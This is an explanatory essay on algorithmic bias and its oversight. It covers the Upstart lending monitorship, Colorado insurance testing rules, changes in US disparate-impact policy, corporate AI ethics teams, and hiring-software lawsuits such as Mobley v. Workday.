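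Upstart runs a lending platform whose AI model decides which applicants qualify for loans and at what price. The company launched it in 2014, saying that unusual data, including education, would help people with short credit histories. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart charged more to people who had attended colleges serving mainly minority students than to otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this. Several Democratic senators wrote to the company, and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (LDF), a civil rights organisation, also took up the complaint.

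Upstart settled the matter with the two groups in December 2020 without admitting wrongdoing. Their contract, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020), named the firm Relman Colfax as monitor. Upstart paid the firm's fee, up to $1.75 million, but the fee could not depend on the findings, and Upstart could not dismiss the firm without good cause. Upstart also had to supply the data the tests required and adopt the monitor's recommendations within a commercially reasonable time.

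All three parties could comment on drafts. Relman Colfax decided what the final versions said, but it could not publish Upstart's specific test results. The two groups promised not to sue Upstart under the lending laws while the agreement lasted. If Upstart refused a recommendation, they could end the agreement and sue for discrimination, but they could not sue to enforce the contract. This arrangement was more independent than HireVue's audit because Upstart's critics helped choose the auditor and saw the full reports, although the public did not.

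Before any testing began, Upstart changed its model to group colleges by their graduates' income instead of their students' average admission test scores. It also adjusted the figures for colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one minority group. For example, if graduates of such a college earned 10% more than the average for these colleges, the model treated the college as 10% above the average for all colleges. Relman Colfax tested only the revised model, so nobody outside the company knows how much difference the changes made.

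### What the monitor found

The monitor found that in early 2021 Upstart approved black applicants less often than white applicants, and women less often than men. Only the approval ratio for black applicants was below 0.90, and it was still below that level a year later. Some groups were also offered higher interest rates, but none of those gaps reached the limit of 0.30. If splitting applicants between groups diluted the results, the real gaps were probably larger.

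Relman Colfax found no evidence that any single input was a close proxy for race, sex or age, but it could not rule out that the model combined harmless-looking inputs into such a proxy.

In May 2021 Upstart's chief executive, Girouard (2021), told Congress that the company had demonstrated to the CFPB that its model caused no unlawful disparate impact, and that automated tests covered every application. A gap is not unlawful in itself, so Relman Colfax's results did not contradict this. Upstart's own analysis for early 2021 also showed a substantial gap for black applicants. The monitor's main contribution was to tell the public about the gap and ask whether the company could reduce it.

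Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) describes a search for less discriminatory alternatives. The firm's technical experts trained many versions of the model, dropping different combinations of inputs and varying the settings that control how the model learns. For each version, they calculated the gaps between groups and an error score for how badly it predicted defaults and early repayments, both of which reduce what a lender earns.

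They discarded most versions because the error rose too much or the gaps did not shrink. They also ruled out any version that created a serious new gap for another group. Two versions received the most attention.

| Compared with Upstart's existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio for black applicants | Higher | Higher still, at least 0.90 |
| Increase in error score | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
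| Applicants accepting loans | Up 3.7% | Up 10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | Down 3.6% | Down 12.2% |

The profit figures assume that the existing model's predictions are exactly right, but the monitor knew that all three models predicted too many defaults. The data also contained no repayment records for people Upstart had turned down, so nobody could tell how many of them would have repaid. Repayment is a better measure of success than a manager's opinion of an employee, but lenders can observe it only for applicants they approve.

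Relman Colfax would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart had already replaced the model under study by the time the firm finished. The firm instead recommended that Upstart apply the same search and standard to later models.

### The disagreement over accuracy

The final dispute was about how much worse an alternative can perform before a lender may reject it. Upstart tested the existing model and the alternative on the same batches of loans and compared their performance on each batch. Relman Colfax asked whether the alternative's average error was within the margin of uncertainty around the existing model's average.

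The two methods can lead to different conclusions. Suppose the existing model's error scores on five batches are 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520, and the alternative's score is about 5 points higher each time. Upstart would conclude that the alternative is worse because its error is higher in every batch. Relman Colfax would answer that the existing model's average of 500 has a standard error of about 7, so Upstart already accepts uncertainty larger than the 5-point increase in error.

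With Upstart's real data, the standard error was 10 points, so Model 2 was within the margin and Model 4 was outside it. The firm also compared simplified models on loans made after the period covered by the training data. One alternative was 8.9 points worse on loans from that period but only 0.4 points worse on the later ones. This suggests that small differences may disappear in use, although the experimenters had used some of the later data to choose the alternative's inputs.

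Upstart reasonably objected to basing the margin on the standard error, which measures how precise an estimated average is and shrinks with more tests. The loss a business can tolerate should not depend on how many tests it runs. Relman Colfax calculated that with 15 batches the margin would be closer to 5 points, which Model 2 would only just satisfy. Some lenders avoid the problem by setting a fixed limit in advance, such as a 5% drop in a standard measure of accuracy.

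But Upstart's alternative had a bigger practical drawback. Engineers build the existing model to score as well as possible on one measure of accuracy, so almost any fairer version will score slightly worse. Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), warned that a lender that insists on equal accuracy will "rarely if ever" adopt a fairer model, and that its testing could become "window-dressing". Upstart replied that it depends on outside lenders and investors who are very sensitive to accuracy, and that its own approach could still reduce gaps substantially. The monitor did not verify that claim.

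Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations. It agreed to test every new model before release and to search for alternatives whenever a ratio fell below 0.90. But it planned to use its newest technique for reducing gaps mainly when a ratio was below 0.80, citing operating costs. The company also called unequal approval rates "an industry-wide challenge", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

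Neither side changed its position on accuracy, and the monitorship ended in March 2024. No court had ruled on a comparable case, and regulators' guidance used phrases such as "approximately equally effective" without defining them. Lending law had therefore established the steps of a review but not which results require a lender to act.

### Insurance rules with a missing test

Colorado has gone further than most states in trying to write a bias test for insurers. Its 2021 law, SB 21-169, addresses unfair discrimination by insurers on grounds including race, religion, sex and disability. It applies to their use of algorithms, predictive models and consumer data from outside sources.

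The state's insurance regulator divided its rules into two sets. The first, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025), covers governance. Insurers must have documented principles, procedures and controls for checking whether their models could discriminate by race. They must also remedy any unfair discrimination they detect through numerical tests "established by the Division".

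The second set was supposed to establish those tests. The regulator published a draft for life insurers in September 2023 and asked for comments by late October, according to Mayer Brown's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulation on AI Testing for Life Insurers* (2023). Insurers don't usually record race either, so the draft relied on a version of the surname and address method that also uses first names.

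The Colorado Division of Insurance has not adopted the tests. Its *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* responds to life insurers who asked how to describe their testing in reports due in December 2024, given that no testing rules existed. A later version excuses life, car and health insurers from describing such tests until the rules are ready, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*. Insurers must still have the required governance committees and procedures, but they don't have to report any comparisons between racial groups.

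Other states are at an earlier stage. Insurance supervision in the United States is mainly a state matter, and the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) coordinates it. The NAIC has developed a set of questions, first called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool and now the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, to help examiners investigate how insurers use AI. Hilton (2025) reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that insurers resisted the tool.

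Twelve states, including California, Florida and Colorado, began a pilot in March 2026. According to a June description by NAIC (2026), they used the questions in examinations of insurers' finances and treatment of customers and in more general inquiries, with extra sections for looking into a company's AI use in more depth. The questions cover discrimination, inaccuracy, privacy and the risk that AI could weaken an insurer's finances, according to Law Week Colorado's *Regulators probe AI oversight in insurance pilot*.

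The pilot was due to run through September. According to NAIC (2026) minutes, the regulators had kept its scope broad so that they could narrow it later, and they promised another chance to comment before any final vote. Coverager's *The NAIC Is Building an AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) reported that they planned to release version 5.0 for 30 days of comment in September and make further changes in the autumn.

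The supplement is closer to a process audit than to a fair-lending review. An examiner could learn from it which models an insurer uses and who is responsible for them, and an insurer cannot dismiss an examiner as easily as a vendor dismissed New York's auditors. But the supplement doesn't give examiners a common measure of bias or a maximum acceptable gap.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

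Much of the pressure on lenders to look for unintended bias came from federal agencies, which have since changed course. President Trump's 2025 Executive Order 14281, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy", rejected much of disparate-impact liability. Bloomberg Government reported that the order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to stop using it in civil rights enforcement.

The CFPB applied the same policy to credit. Its rule, which took effect on July 21, 2026, removed every reference to disparate impact from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). The Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026) explains that the CFPB now reads those words as covering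 a lender's reasons for a decision but not its effects.

Greenberg Traurig cautioned that courts may disagree with this reading. The rule also did not change the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that borrowers can bring disparate-impact claims under that Act. Mortgage borrowers therefore have stronger protection than people who take out personal loans on Upstart's platform.

The same rule restricted special-purpose credit programmes, which offer better terms to disadvantaged groups. During its dispute with the monitor, Upstart had proposed one to reduce disparities, but the two advocacy groups and Relman Colfax declined to take part. The National Consumer Law Center, which campaigns for borrowers, wrote in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the rule practically eliminates such programmes at for-profit lenders.

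Bank supervisors loosened a different set of expectations in April 2026, when the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) replaced SR 11-7. The older guidance, in place since 2011, covered how banks should check that their models were sound. The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. Supervisors can still act if poor checking leads to unsafe practices or breaks another law, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management*.

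The guidance excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) quoted the regulators as calling both "novel and rapidly evolving". The regulators planned to ask the public for information about them. The guidance covers other AI models and is aimed at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. It would therefore apply to a large bank's model that predicts defaults, but not to a chatbot that reads loan applications.

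CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) noted that the change also retired a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. Relman Colfax had relied on that bulletin to argue that a lender should replace an input if another would predict about as well and discriminate less.

The Justice Department took a similar position on employment in a June 2026 opinion. The opinion did not change the law, but Bloomberg Government reported that it could complicate employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for unintended bias.

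State law can fill part of the gap. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) pointed out that claims under state disparate-impact laws survive the opinion. The insurance pilot also went ahead under state authority. But the states have not moved in one direction. Colorado kept its insurance law the same year it repealed its broader duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

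### What other industries could copy

Upstart's lending deployments varied, although opponents of standard audits exempt lending because they think its deployments are alike. One model served many banks with different prices, approval limits and applicants, which is why Relman Colfax called the analysis "unusually complex". To handle this, the firm used a standard loan and the limits of one large partner bank, so the results may not hold for every other bank. An auditor could still test a hiring vendor's model in the same way, then repeat the calculation with each employer's cut-off.

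Employers would find it harder to copy lenders' search for alternatives. A lender can test each new model against years of repayments and estimate its cost in money, but an employer may have only a few dozen performance reviews. The retailer could compare versions of its hiring program that ignore employment gaps, but it would know much less about how well the additional applicants would do the job. Pymetrics did search for models with smaller gaps between groups, and many of those models still had adverse impact in use.

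Supervision is easier to extend because it depends on legal powers that a legislature can grant, but examiners also need a test to apply. Colorado's insurance regulator can require tests but has not specified them. Relman Colfax did have a test, which it used on Upstart's model, but it could not make the company accept the result. An examiner with both legal powers and a test could see confidential data without the elaborate safeguards that slowed the Upstart tests, and could order a company to explain why it had rejected a fairer model.

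So the exception is a poor argument against outside audits in other industries. It supports requiring records, access and a common procedure there too, though it is less certain how much accuracy a fairer model would lose. Legislators would also have to decide how much lost accuracy a company must accept, since Upstart agreed to nearly everything else but kept the final choice for itself.

Better records might be the easiest place to begin. Mortgage lenders already collect applicants' race and report individual loans in a public database. Upstart and its critics could not agree on accuracy, but they jointly recommended doing the same for personal loans, car loans, credit cards and student loans.

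## Whether company leaders remove bias when it costs money

Upstart kept the right to choose between a more accurate model and a fairer one, and people who want companies to handle bias themselves think companies should make that choice. Their argument therefore depends on company leaders and on the arrangements that give weight to a company's stated values when they conflict with its other goals.

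At the retailer, that structure would start with a written commitment to treat applicants fairly. The commitment would be easy to ignore on its own, so a senior manager would also have the power to stop the hiring program, and her bonus would depend on more than how cheaply stores fill vacancies. An analyst who reported an impact ratio of 0.5 would keep his job even if his boss hated the result. Every year, the board would ask for the figures and for an account of what managers had done about the bad ones.

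How much of this a company needs depends on what bias does to its profits.

### When bias loses money, costs nothing or pays

The economist Gary Becker argued in *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957) that prejudice costs money. He modelled a prejudiced employer as one who acts as if hiring someone from a disliked group cost more than the wage. This perceived cost is w(1 + d), where w is the wage and d is the strength of the prejudice.

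Suppose men and women are equally good store managers, but local prejudice has pushed women's pay down to $50,000 while men earn $60,000. An employer with a d of 0.3 treats a woman as if she cost $65,000, so it hires a man for $60,000. An unprejudiced rival hires the woman and saves $10,000. If competition is strong enough, the rival can cut prices and expand, and its demand for women managers pushes up their pay.

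There is some evidence that firms that discriminate are more likely to fail. In *Are Firms that Discriminate More Likely to Go Out of Business?*, Devah Pager (2016) followed up on New York employers from an earlier experiment with matched black and white job seekers. Six years later, 36% of the employers that had discriminated had closed, compared with 17% of the others. The sample was small, and badly run firms may be more likely both to discriminate and to fail. Becker also recognised that competition does not protect against discrimination when customers are prejudiced, because an employer can then make money by indulging them.

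A different problem is that employers can discriminate without any prejudice. Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow developed this theory of statistical discrimination in the early 1970s. An employer who can't measure ability precisely may combine a person's own score with the average for that person's group:

predicted ability = r × own score + (1 − r) × group average

Here r is the reliability of the score, from 0 to 1. Suppose r is 0.6, men average 70 and women average 60. A man who scores 80 gets a prediction of 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 70 = 76, but a woman with the same score gets 72. An employer that interviews only people with a prediction of 75 or more interviews the man but not the woman. US law forbids an employer to use sex in this way, but a program can do something similar by using employment gaps. The employer won't lose out to competitors, because the predictions are right on average. The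 averages may result from earlier discrimination, since people who expect employers to reject them have less reason to train for the job.

The retailer's deduction for years out of work could affect profits in three ways. First, if people with gaps make equally good managers, the deduction loses the retailer money by turning good candidates away. Its leaders then only need to discover the loss to have a financial reason to remove the deduction, but this is difficult because the retailer never sees how the women it rejected would have performed.

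Reducing bias might make no difference to profits. Emily Black, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas (2022) explain in *Model Multiplicity* that developers can often build several models that are equally accurate overall but make different decisions about individuals. One of them may have a smaller gap between groups, but leaders have to pay someone to look for it and let that person delay a launch.

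If people with gaps in their work history really do leave the job sooner, the deduction makes the company money. Even leaders with good information would then have to accept lower profits to remove it, as Upstart's leaders would have had to with a fairer model, and defend that decision to owners and rivals.

Bias can also be profitable when nobody intends it. For *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019), Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker ran a social media advertisement for careers in science and technology in 191 countries. They wanted it to reach men and women equally, but over 20% more men saw it. Reaching as many women would have cost more because other advertisers were bidding more for young women's attention, so an algorithm designed to get the most views for the money showed the advertisement to more men.

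### A health score that used cost in place of need

The best-documented case of a company fixing a biased product comes from health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that gave patients a risk score. Hospitals used such scores to choose people for programmes with extra nursing and easier appointments. At the hospital in the study, patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically, and doctors decided whether other patients above the 55th percentile should join.

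The program didn't use race. It predicted how much each patient would cost in the following year, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had worse access to care. A black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that if equally sick patients had the same chance of qualifying, the black share of those enrolled automatically would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%.

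The program predicted cost about equally accurately for both groups. A developer who checked only whether it predicted cost well, as its engineers had designed it to do, would have found no bias.

The researchers took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own records of about 3.7 million patients. It found that black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The two teams then tried a score that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

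Press reports identified the manufacturer as Optum, part of the health company UnitedHealth Group. Optum said that its model predicted cost very well, as intended, and that hospitals should use the score alongside doctors' judgement. In a letter, New York's insurance and health regulators demanded that UnitedHealth stop using the program unless it could show that the program wasn't discriminatory.

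The manufacturer deserves credit for checking the result and helping with a remedy, but it had the records all along and apparently hadn't made the comparison until outsiders did. The remedy also cost little, because it required changing what the score predicts, not building a new product. An insurer that buys the score mainly to reduce its bills might still prefer the old one. The experiment provides no evidence about how company leaders would respond to that customer.

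### Projects that Amazon and Twitter could afford to drop

Amazon's abandoned hiring tool is often cited as a case of a company finding bias in its own system. Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters described it in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), based on interviews with five people who knew about the project. From 2014, a team in Edinburgh built 500 models that rated candidates from one to five stars. The team trained them on ten years of résumés, mostly from men. The models marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain".

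Amazon's engineers noticed the problem by 2015 and made the models neutral towards those terms, but they couldn't be sure the models wouldn't discriminate in other ways. By early 2017, executives had lost hope in the project and Amazon had disbanded the team. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though Reuters' sources said recruiters had looked at its recommendations.

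Amazon's project is decent evidence that engineers can find bias before a system is fully in use, but weaker evidence that leaders will give up money to remove it. The models also recommended unqualified people almost at random, so Amazon lost very little by ending the project. The public learned about it only because former insiders talked to a reporter.

Twitter also had a cheap decision to make, about a program that cropped large pictures for users' feeds. In 2020 users complained that the program favoured white faces. Kyra Yee, Uthaipon Tantipongpipat and Shubhanshu Mishra of Twitter tested it for *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021) and found that it favoured women over men by 8% and white people over black people by 4%. Twitter began showing whole pictures on phones instead. Its staff studied the program carefully and published the results, and their managers acted on them, but no revenue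 depended on the program.

### Axon's ethics board

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had a more expensive choice. In 2018 it set up an ethics board of outside experts in law, policing and AI. The board advised in June 2019 that face recognition was not reliable enough for body cameras, particularly because its accuracy differed between races and sexes. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, agreed not to sell body cameras with face recognition for the time being, although police forces might have bought them.

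But Axon's board had no power to stop a release. In 2022 it voted 8 to 4 against a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Smith announced that Axon would develop such drones for use in schools. Nine board members resigned. Smith, who had already paused the project, said it was unfortunate that they had left before Axon could address their questions. Axon later set up a new advisory council.

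In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compared faces with a list of about 7,000 people, according to the Associated Press. Up to 50 officers took part. Axon called the trial early field research, not a product launch, and said that accuracy had improved since 2019. But it acknowledged that distance, lighting and camera angle still affected the results, possibly more for people with darker skin. Barry Friedman, the law professor who chaired the original board, worried that the company was going ahead without enough public debate or outside testing.

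Better technology is a legitimate reason to reconsider a ban, but Axon alone could decide that the technology was now good enough. An advisory board can raise objections with company leaders, and its members can embarrass the company by resigning, though they can do that only once.

Larger companies have also given up sales of face recognition, mostly under public pressure. In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM said it would stop offering general-purpose face recognition, and Amazon suspended police use of its program for a year. Amazon later extended the ban indefinitely. It had spent much of 2019 disputing the outside audit that found high error rates for darker-skinned women. Amazon's change of policy shows that leaders can refuse revenue, although keeping that revenue could also have hurt the company at the time.

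### The ethics teams at Google, Twitter and Microsoft

Staff who check for bias can be the easiest for a company to cut or quarrel with. Google denied that it had fired Timnit Gebru in December 2020 over her criticism of large language models. Its head of AI, Jeff Dean, said her paper ignored relevant research and didn't meet the company's standards. He said Gebru had set conditions for staying and Google had accepted her resignation. Two months later Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, saying she had broken its security rules by moving confidential files out of the company.

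After an internal inquiry, Google promised to judge senior executives partly on diversity and inclusion. This was close to what a moral structure requires, because it tied executives' assessments to something other than growth. But in February 2025, Google dropped its targets for hiring from under-represented groups, citing recent court decisions and its obligations as a federal contractor. The targets concerned its own workforce, not its AI products, but dropping them shows how quickly a voluntary commitment can change with the political climate.

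Google also broke up the team that reviewed new products against its AI principles, as *Wired* reported in January 2024. Google said that the reorganisation would strengthen the work and extend it across the company.

After taking over Twitter, Elon Musk dismissed about half of its staff in November 2022, including nearly all of the team responsible for the ethics of its algorithms, which had worked on the cropping study. Musk said there was no choice because the company was losing more than $4 million a day. The team's earlier success had depended on managers who wanted its findings, and Musk had other priorities.

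Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 people at its largest, in 2020, according to *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* (2023), by Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer. A reorganisation in October 2022 left about seven. In a recorded meeting about that change, a Microsoft vice-president told the team that senior executives were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Microsoft eliminated the rest of the team in March 2023, during a round of 10,000 job cuts.

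Microsoft said that it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI over six years, both in product teams and in a central office that still sets the rules. This may well be true. A small separate team can have less influence than specialists who sit with the engineers, so the number of ethics teams is a poor measure of bias in a company's products. But staff at all three companies could do nothing to protect their own positions.

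### What ethics staff say about their work

Three interview studies suggest that these were not isolated disputes. For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd interviewed people at Silicon Valley companies whose job was to deal with ethical problems. They found that these "ethics owners" had to fit their work to three beliefs common among their colleagues: that talented engineers could work out the right answer for themselves, that technical tools could solve ethical problems, and that a company could do only what the market allowed. An ethics owner who wanted to stop a profitable product had to argue against all three beliefs.

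Bogdana Rakova, Jingying Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021). Most organisations acted on responsible AI only under outside pressure, such as bad press or a new regulation. Employees often did this work on top of their official jobs, and managers judged them by measures that ignored it. The interviewees wanted leaders to make the work part of people's goals and to give someone the power to hold up a product. Co-author Rumman Chowdhury later led Twitter's ethics group and lost her job in Elon Musk's layoffs there.

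Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. Their interviewees struggled to get attention in companies that rewarded product launches. Fairness was hard to express as a number that would count towards a team's targets, and frequent reorganisations broke up the personal relationships they relied on to get anything done. People who raised problems risked their careers, which was especially hard for those from marginalised groups. Andrew Smart, a co-author, worked at Google and had helped to write the five-stage internal audit procedure.

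The people who volunteered for these studies may have been unusually frustrated, and executives might describe the same events differently. None of the researchers measured whether the products were biased. But the three groups of interviewees described much the same obstacles over several years. In most cases, the obstacle was that the company lacked part of the moral structure that defenders of company checks rely on.

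### Whether better management leads to fairer results

The strongest evidence that leaders can reduce bias comes from studies of people, not software. In *Accounting for the Gap*, Emilio Castilla (2015) followed almost 9,000 employees of a large US company. Women, ethnic minorities and people born abroad had been getting smaller performance-related rewards than white American men with the same job, manager and performance scores. The gap shrank after the company's leaders made managers accountable for their pay decisions and let senior staff see the figures.

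*Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), by Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly, used three decades of data from 708 US workplaces and found that diversity training had little effect on who became a manager. Making particular people responsible for progress on diversity worked better, and the effects were stronger at firms whose federal contracts required them to take action. Leadership and legal pressure seem to have worked together.

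Neither result comes from an experiment, and pay decisions are easier to follow than the output of a hiring program. Still, the company Castilla studied compared similar people, showed the result to someone senior and made a manager explain it, and the retailer would need to do the same.

Recent surveys of AI governance are less useful because they mostly measure benefits to the company, and higher profits don't show that rejected applicants got fairer decisions. In a 2025 survey of 975 senior executives by the consultancy EY, companies that monitored their AI systems closely were more likely to report gains in revenue and savings. McKinsey's 2025 survey similarly found that companies where the chief executive oversaw AI governance reported larger effects on profit. EY and McKinsey both sell advice on AI, and the answers are executives' own estimates. The link may also exist because well-run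 companies are better at both governance and business.

### How liability changes the calculation

A law can make a profitable biased rule unprofitable. A company that cares only about money will keep the rule as long as the profit from it exceeds the probability of losing a lawsuit multiplied by the cost of losing. Until recently, that probability has been low for hiring software. *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (Wiessner, Reuters, 2026) reported that experts thought there had been few lawsuits because many applicants don't know when employers use AI and because suing over new technology is complicated.

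The main test is *Mobley v. Workday*, which began in California in February 2023. Workday sells recruitment software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley, who is black, over 40 and disabled, had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used it and got none. According to a 2025 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, four other people over 40 joined his lawsuit and said they had applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and had nearly always been turned down without an interview.

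Workday doesn't employ these people, so the court first had to decide whether they could sue it. It rejected the idea that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing suggested that it recruited candidates. But it accepted that Workday could be an "agent" of the employers if they had given it their usual task of rejecting and advancing candidates, as Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains.

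In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin also let claims under California's discrimination law go ahead. She held that a company acting for an employer is directly liable for its own part in the discrimination, rejecting Workday's argument that it could be liable only if its customers were (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). Applicants who lived outside California could bring these claims too, because they alleged that Workday designed and ran the tools from its California headquarters. She also allowed one woman's claim that the software could infer illness from medical leave and similar patterns, which is much like the retailer's deduction for employment gaps.

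These rulings matter for leaders at software companies because a vendor that is liable for its own conduct has a reason to check its model for bias before selling it. If only employers were liable, the vendor could treat bias as its customers' problem.

The age claims cover the most people. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a single case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). It found they had sufficiently alleged a "unified policy" of using Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. In March 2026 Lin ruled that job applicants, as well as employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, HR Dive (2026) reported. Workday pointed out that two federal appeals courts had held the opposite. In July Lin refused to let the company appeal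 immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

More than 15,000 people have joined the lawsuit against Workday. In two filings on November 10, 2026, described in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company asked the court to break up that group and to reject wider classes based on race, sex, age and disability. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored the overwhelming majority of those who joined. It adds that the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data the two sides had exchanged didn't include it. Applicants also reported the same silence and rejections from the nearly 500 employers that hadn't switched on any of the disputed features as from the 112 that had. This last point is serious, because people who apply for hundreds of jobs will get many rejections whatever software employers use.

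Workday also makes a version of the argument from context. It says that each customer chooses and configures the features and that recruiters make the decisions, so a court could judge Workday's role only job by job. That may be right for some deployments. But if the court agrees, most of the 15,000 would have to sue separately, each over a single rejection, and few could afford to. The expected cost of a biased model would then fall sharply without any change to the model.

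The judge is due to hear both sides on March 9, 2027. No court has decided whether Workday's tools are biased, and Workday denies that they are. It told HR Dive that its recruiting tools "are not trained to use — or even identify — protected characteristics". That would rule out discrimination through direct use of traits such as race, but the health risk score was biased even though it didn't use race.

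### The case against Eightfold

Two job seekers are trying a different approach in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, a January 2026 suit that doesn't require them to prove bias. Eightfold's customers include Microsoft, Chevron and Bayer. The job seekers say that Eightfold collects data about applicants from sources such as social media profiles, and that its rankings of them are therefore consumer reports, like the credit files lenders use, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gives people the right to know about such reports and correct mistakes in them. The complaint alleges that Eightfold labelled people with terms such as "team player" or "introvert" before any human read their applications, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026).

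Eightfold denies scraping social media (Fisher Phillips, *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*). In April it asked a federal court to dismiss the job applicants' lawsuit, arguing that it makes software which employers use internally on information that applicants supply (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). It replied to the applicants' objections in July (MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026).

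A win for the applicants would mean that applicants learn when a program has scored them. But it would not by itself make any score fairer, because an accurate report can still lead to a biased decision.

### Whether testing creates evidence against the company

Liability can also discourage companies from looking for bias, because rejected applicants could use a bad test result in court.

Workday found a way to limit this risk. The applicants asked for the data from its bias tests, and on May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that she found the data protected by attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential, because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to advise the company. Workday had also told the court that it ran the tests for legal,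 not commercial, purposes and hadn't given the data to a regulator.

The applicants pointed to a Workday fact sheet that publicized its bias testing. Beeler held that Workday didn't give up the privilege by mentioning outside the lawsuit that the tests existed. A few weeks later, Workday told Reuters that "we rigorously test our products" to confirm that they don't harm protected groups. Workday may have run other tests for its engineers, and nothing suggests that the statement is false. But the company can cite its testing in public while keeping the data from the people who say the product harmed them. In 2025, in an earlier dispute, Workday had told the court that the material it used to evaluate bias had no data on which groups people belonged to (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, 2025).

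The applicants could not get the employers' records from Workday either, because its contracts say that customers own the records. When the applicants sent legal demands to the customers, some told them to ask Workday. The court did order Workday to hand over reports on its own workforce, since it uses the same tools for hiring.

Based on the ruling, Maatman and colleagues, who are lawyers, advise companies to have their own lawyers direct bias tests. That could encourage testing by companies that would otherwise be afraid to know the results. It could also keep the results from the engineers who could fix the model, because using the results for business purposes might weaken the claim to privilege.

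But not testing can be risky too. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) says that if an employer fails to keep data on adverse impact, a court or agency may infer adverse impact from the missing records.

Some invented figures illustrate how much these rules matter. Suppose the deduction for employment gaps saves the retailer $20,000 a year because it hires fewer people who leave early. Suppose also that losing a lawsuit would cost $1 million and a bias test costs $5,000.

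| The retailer's choice | Saving from the deduction | Cost of the test | Yearly chance of losing a lawsuit | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't test, keeps the deduction | $20,000 | $0 | 1% | $10,000 gain |
| Tests, finds a gap, keeps the deduction | $20,000 | $5,000 | 5% | $35,000 loss |
| Tests, finds a gap, drops the deduction | $0 | $5,000 | close to 0% | $5,000 loss |

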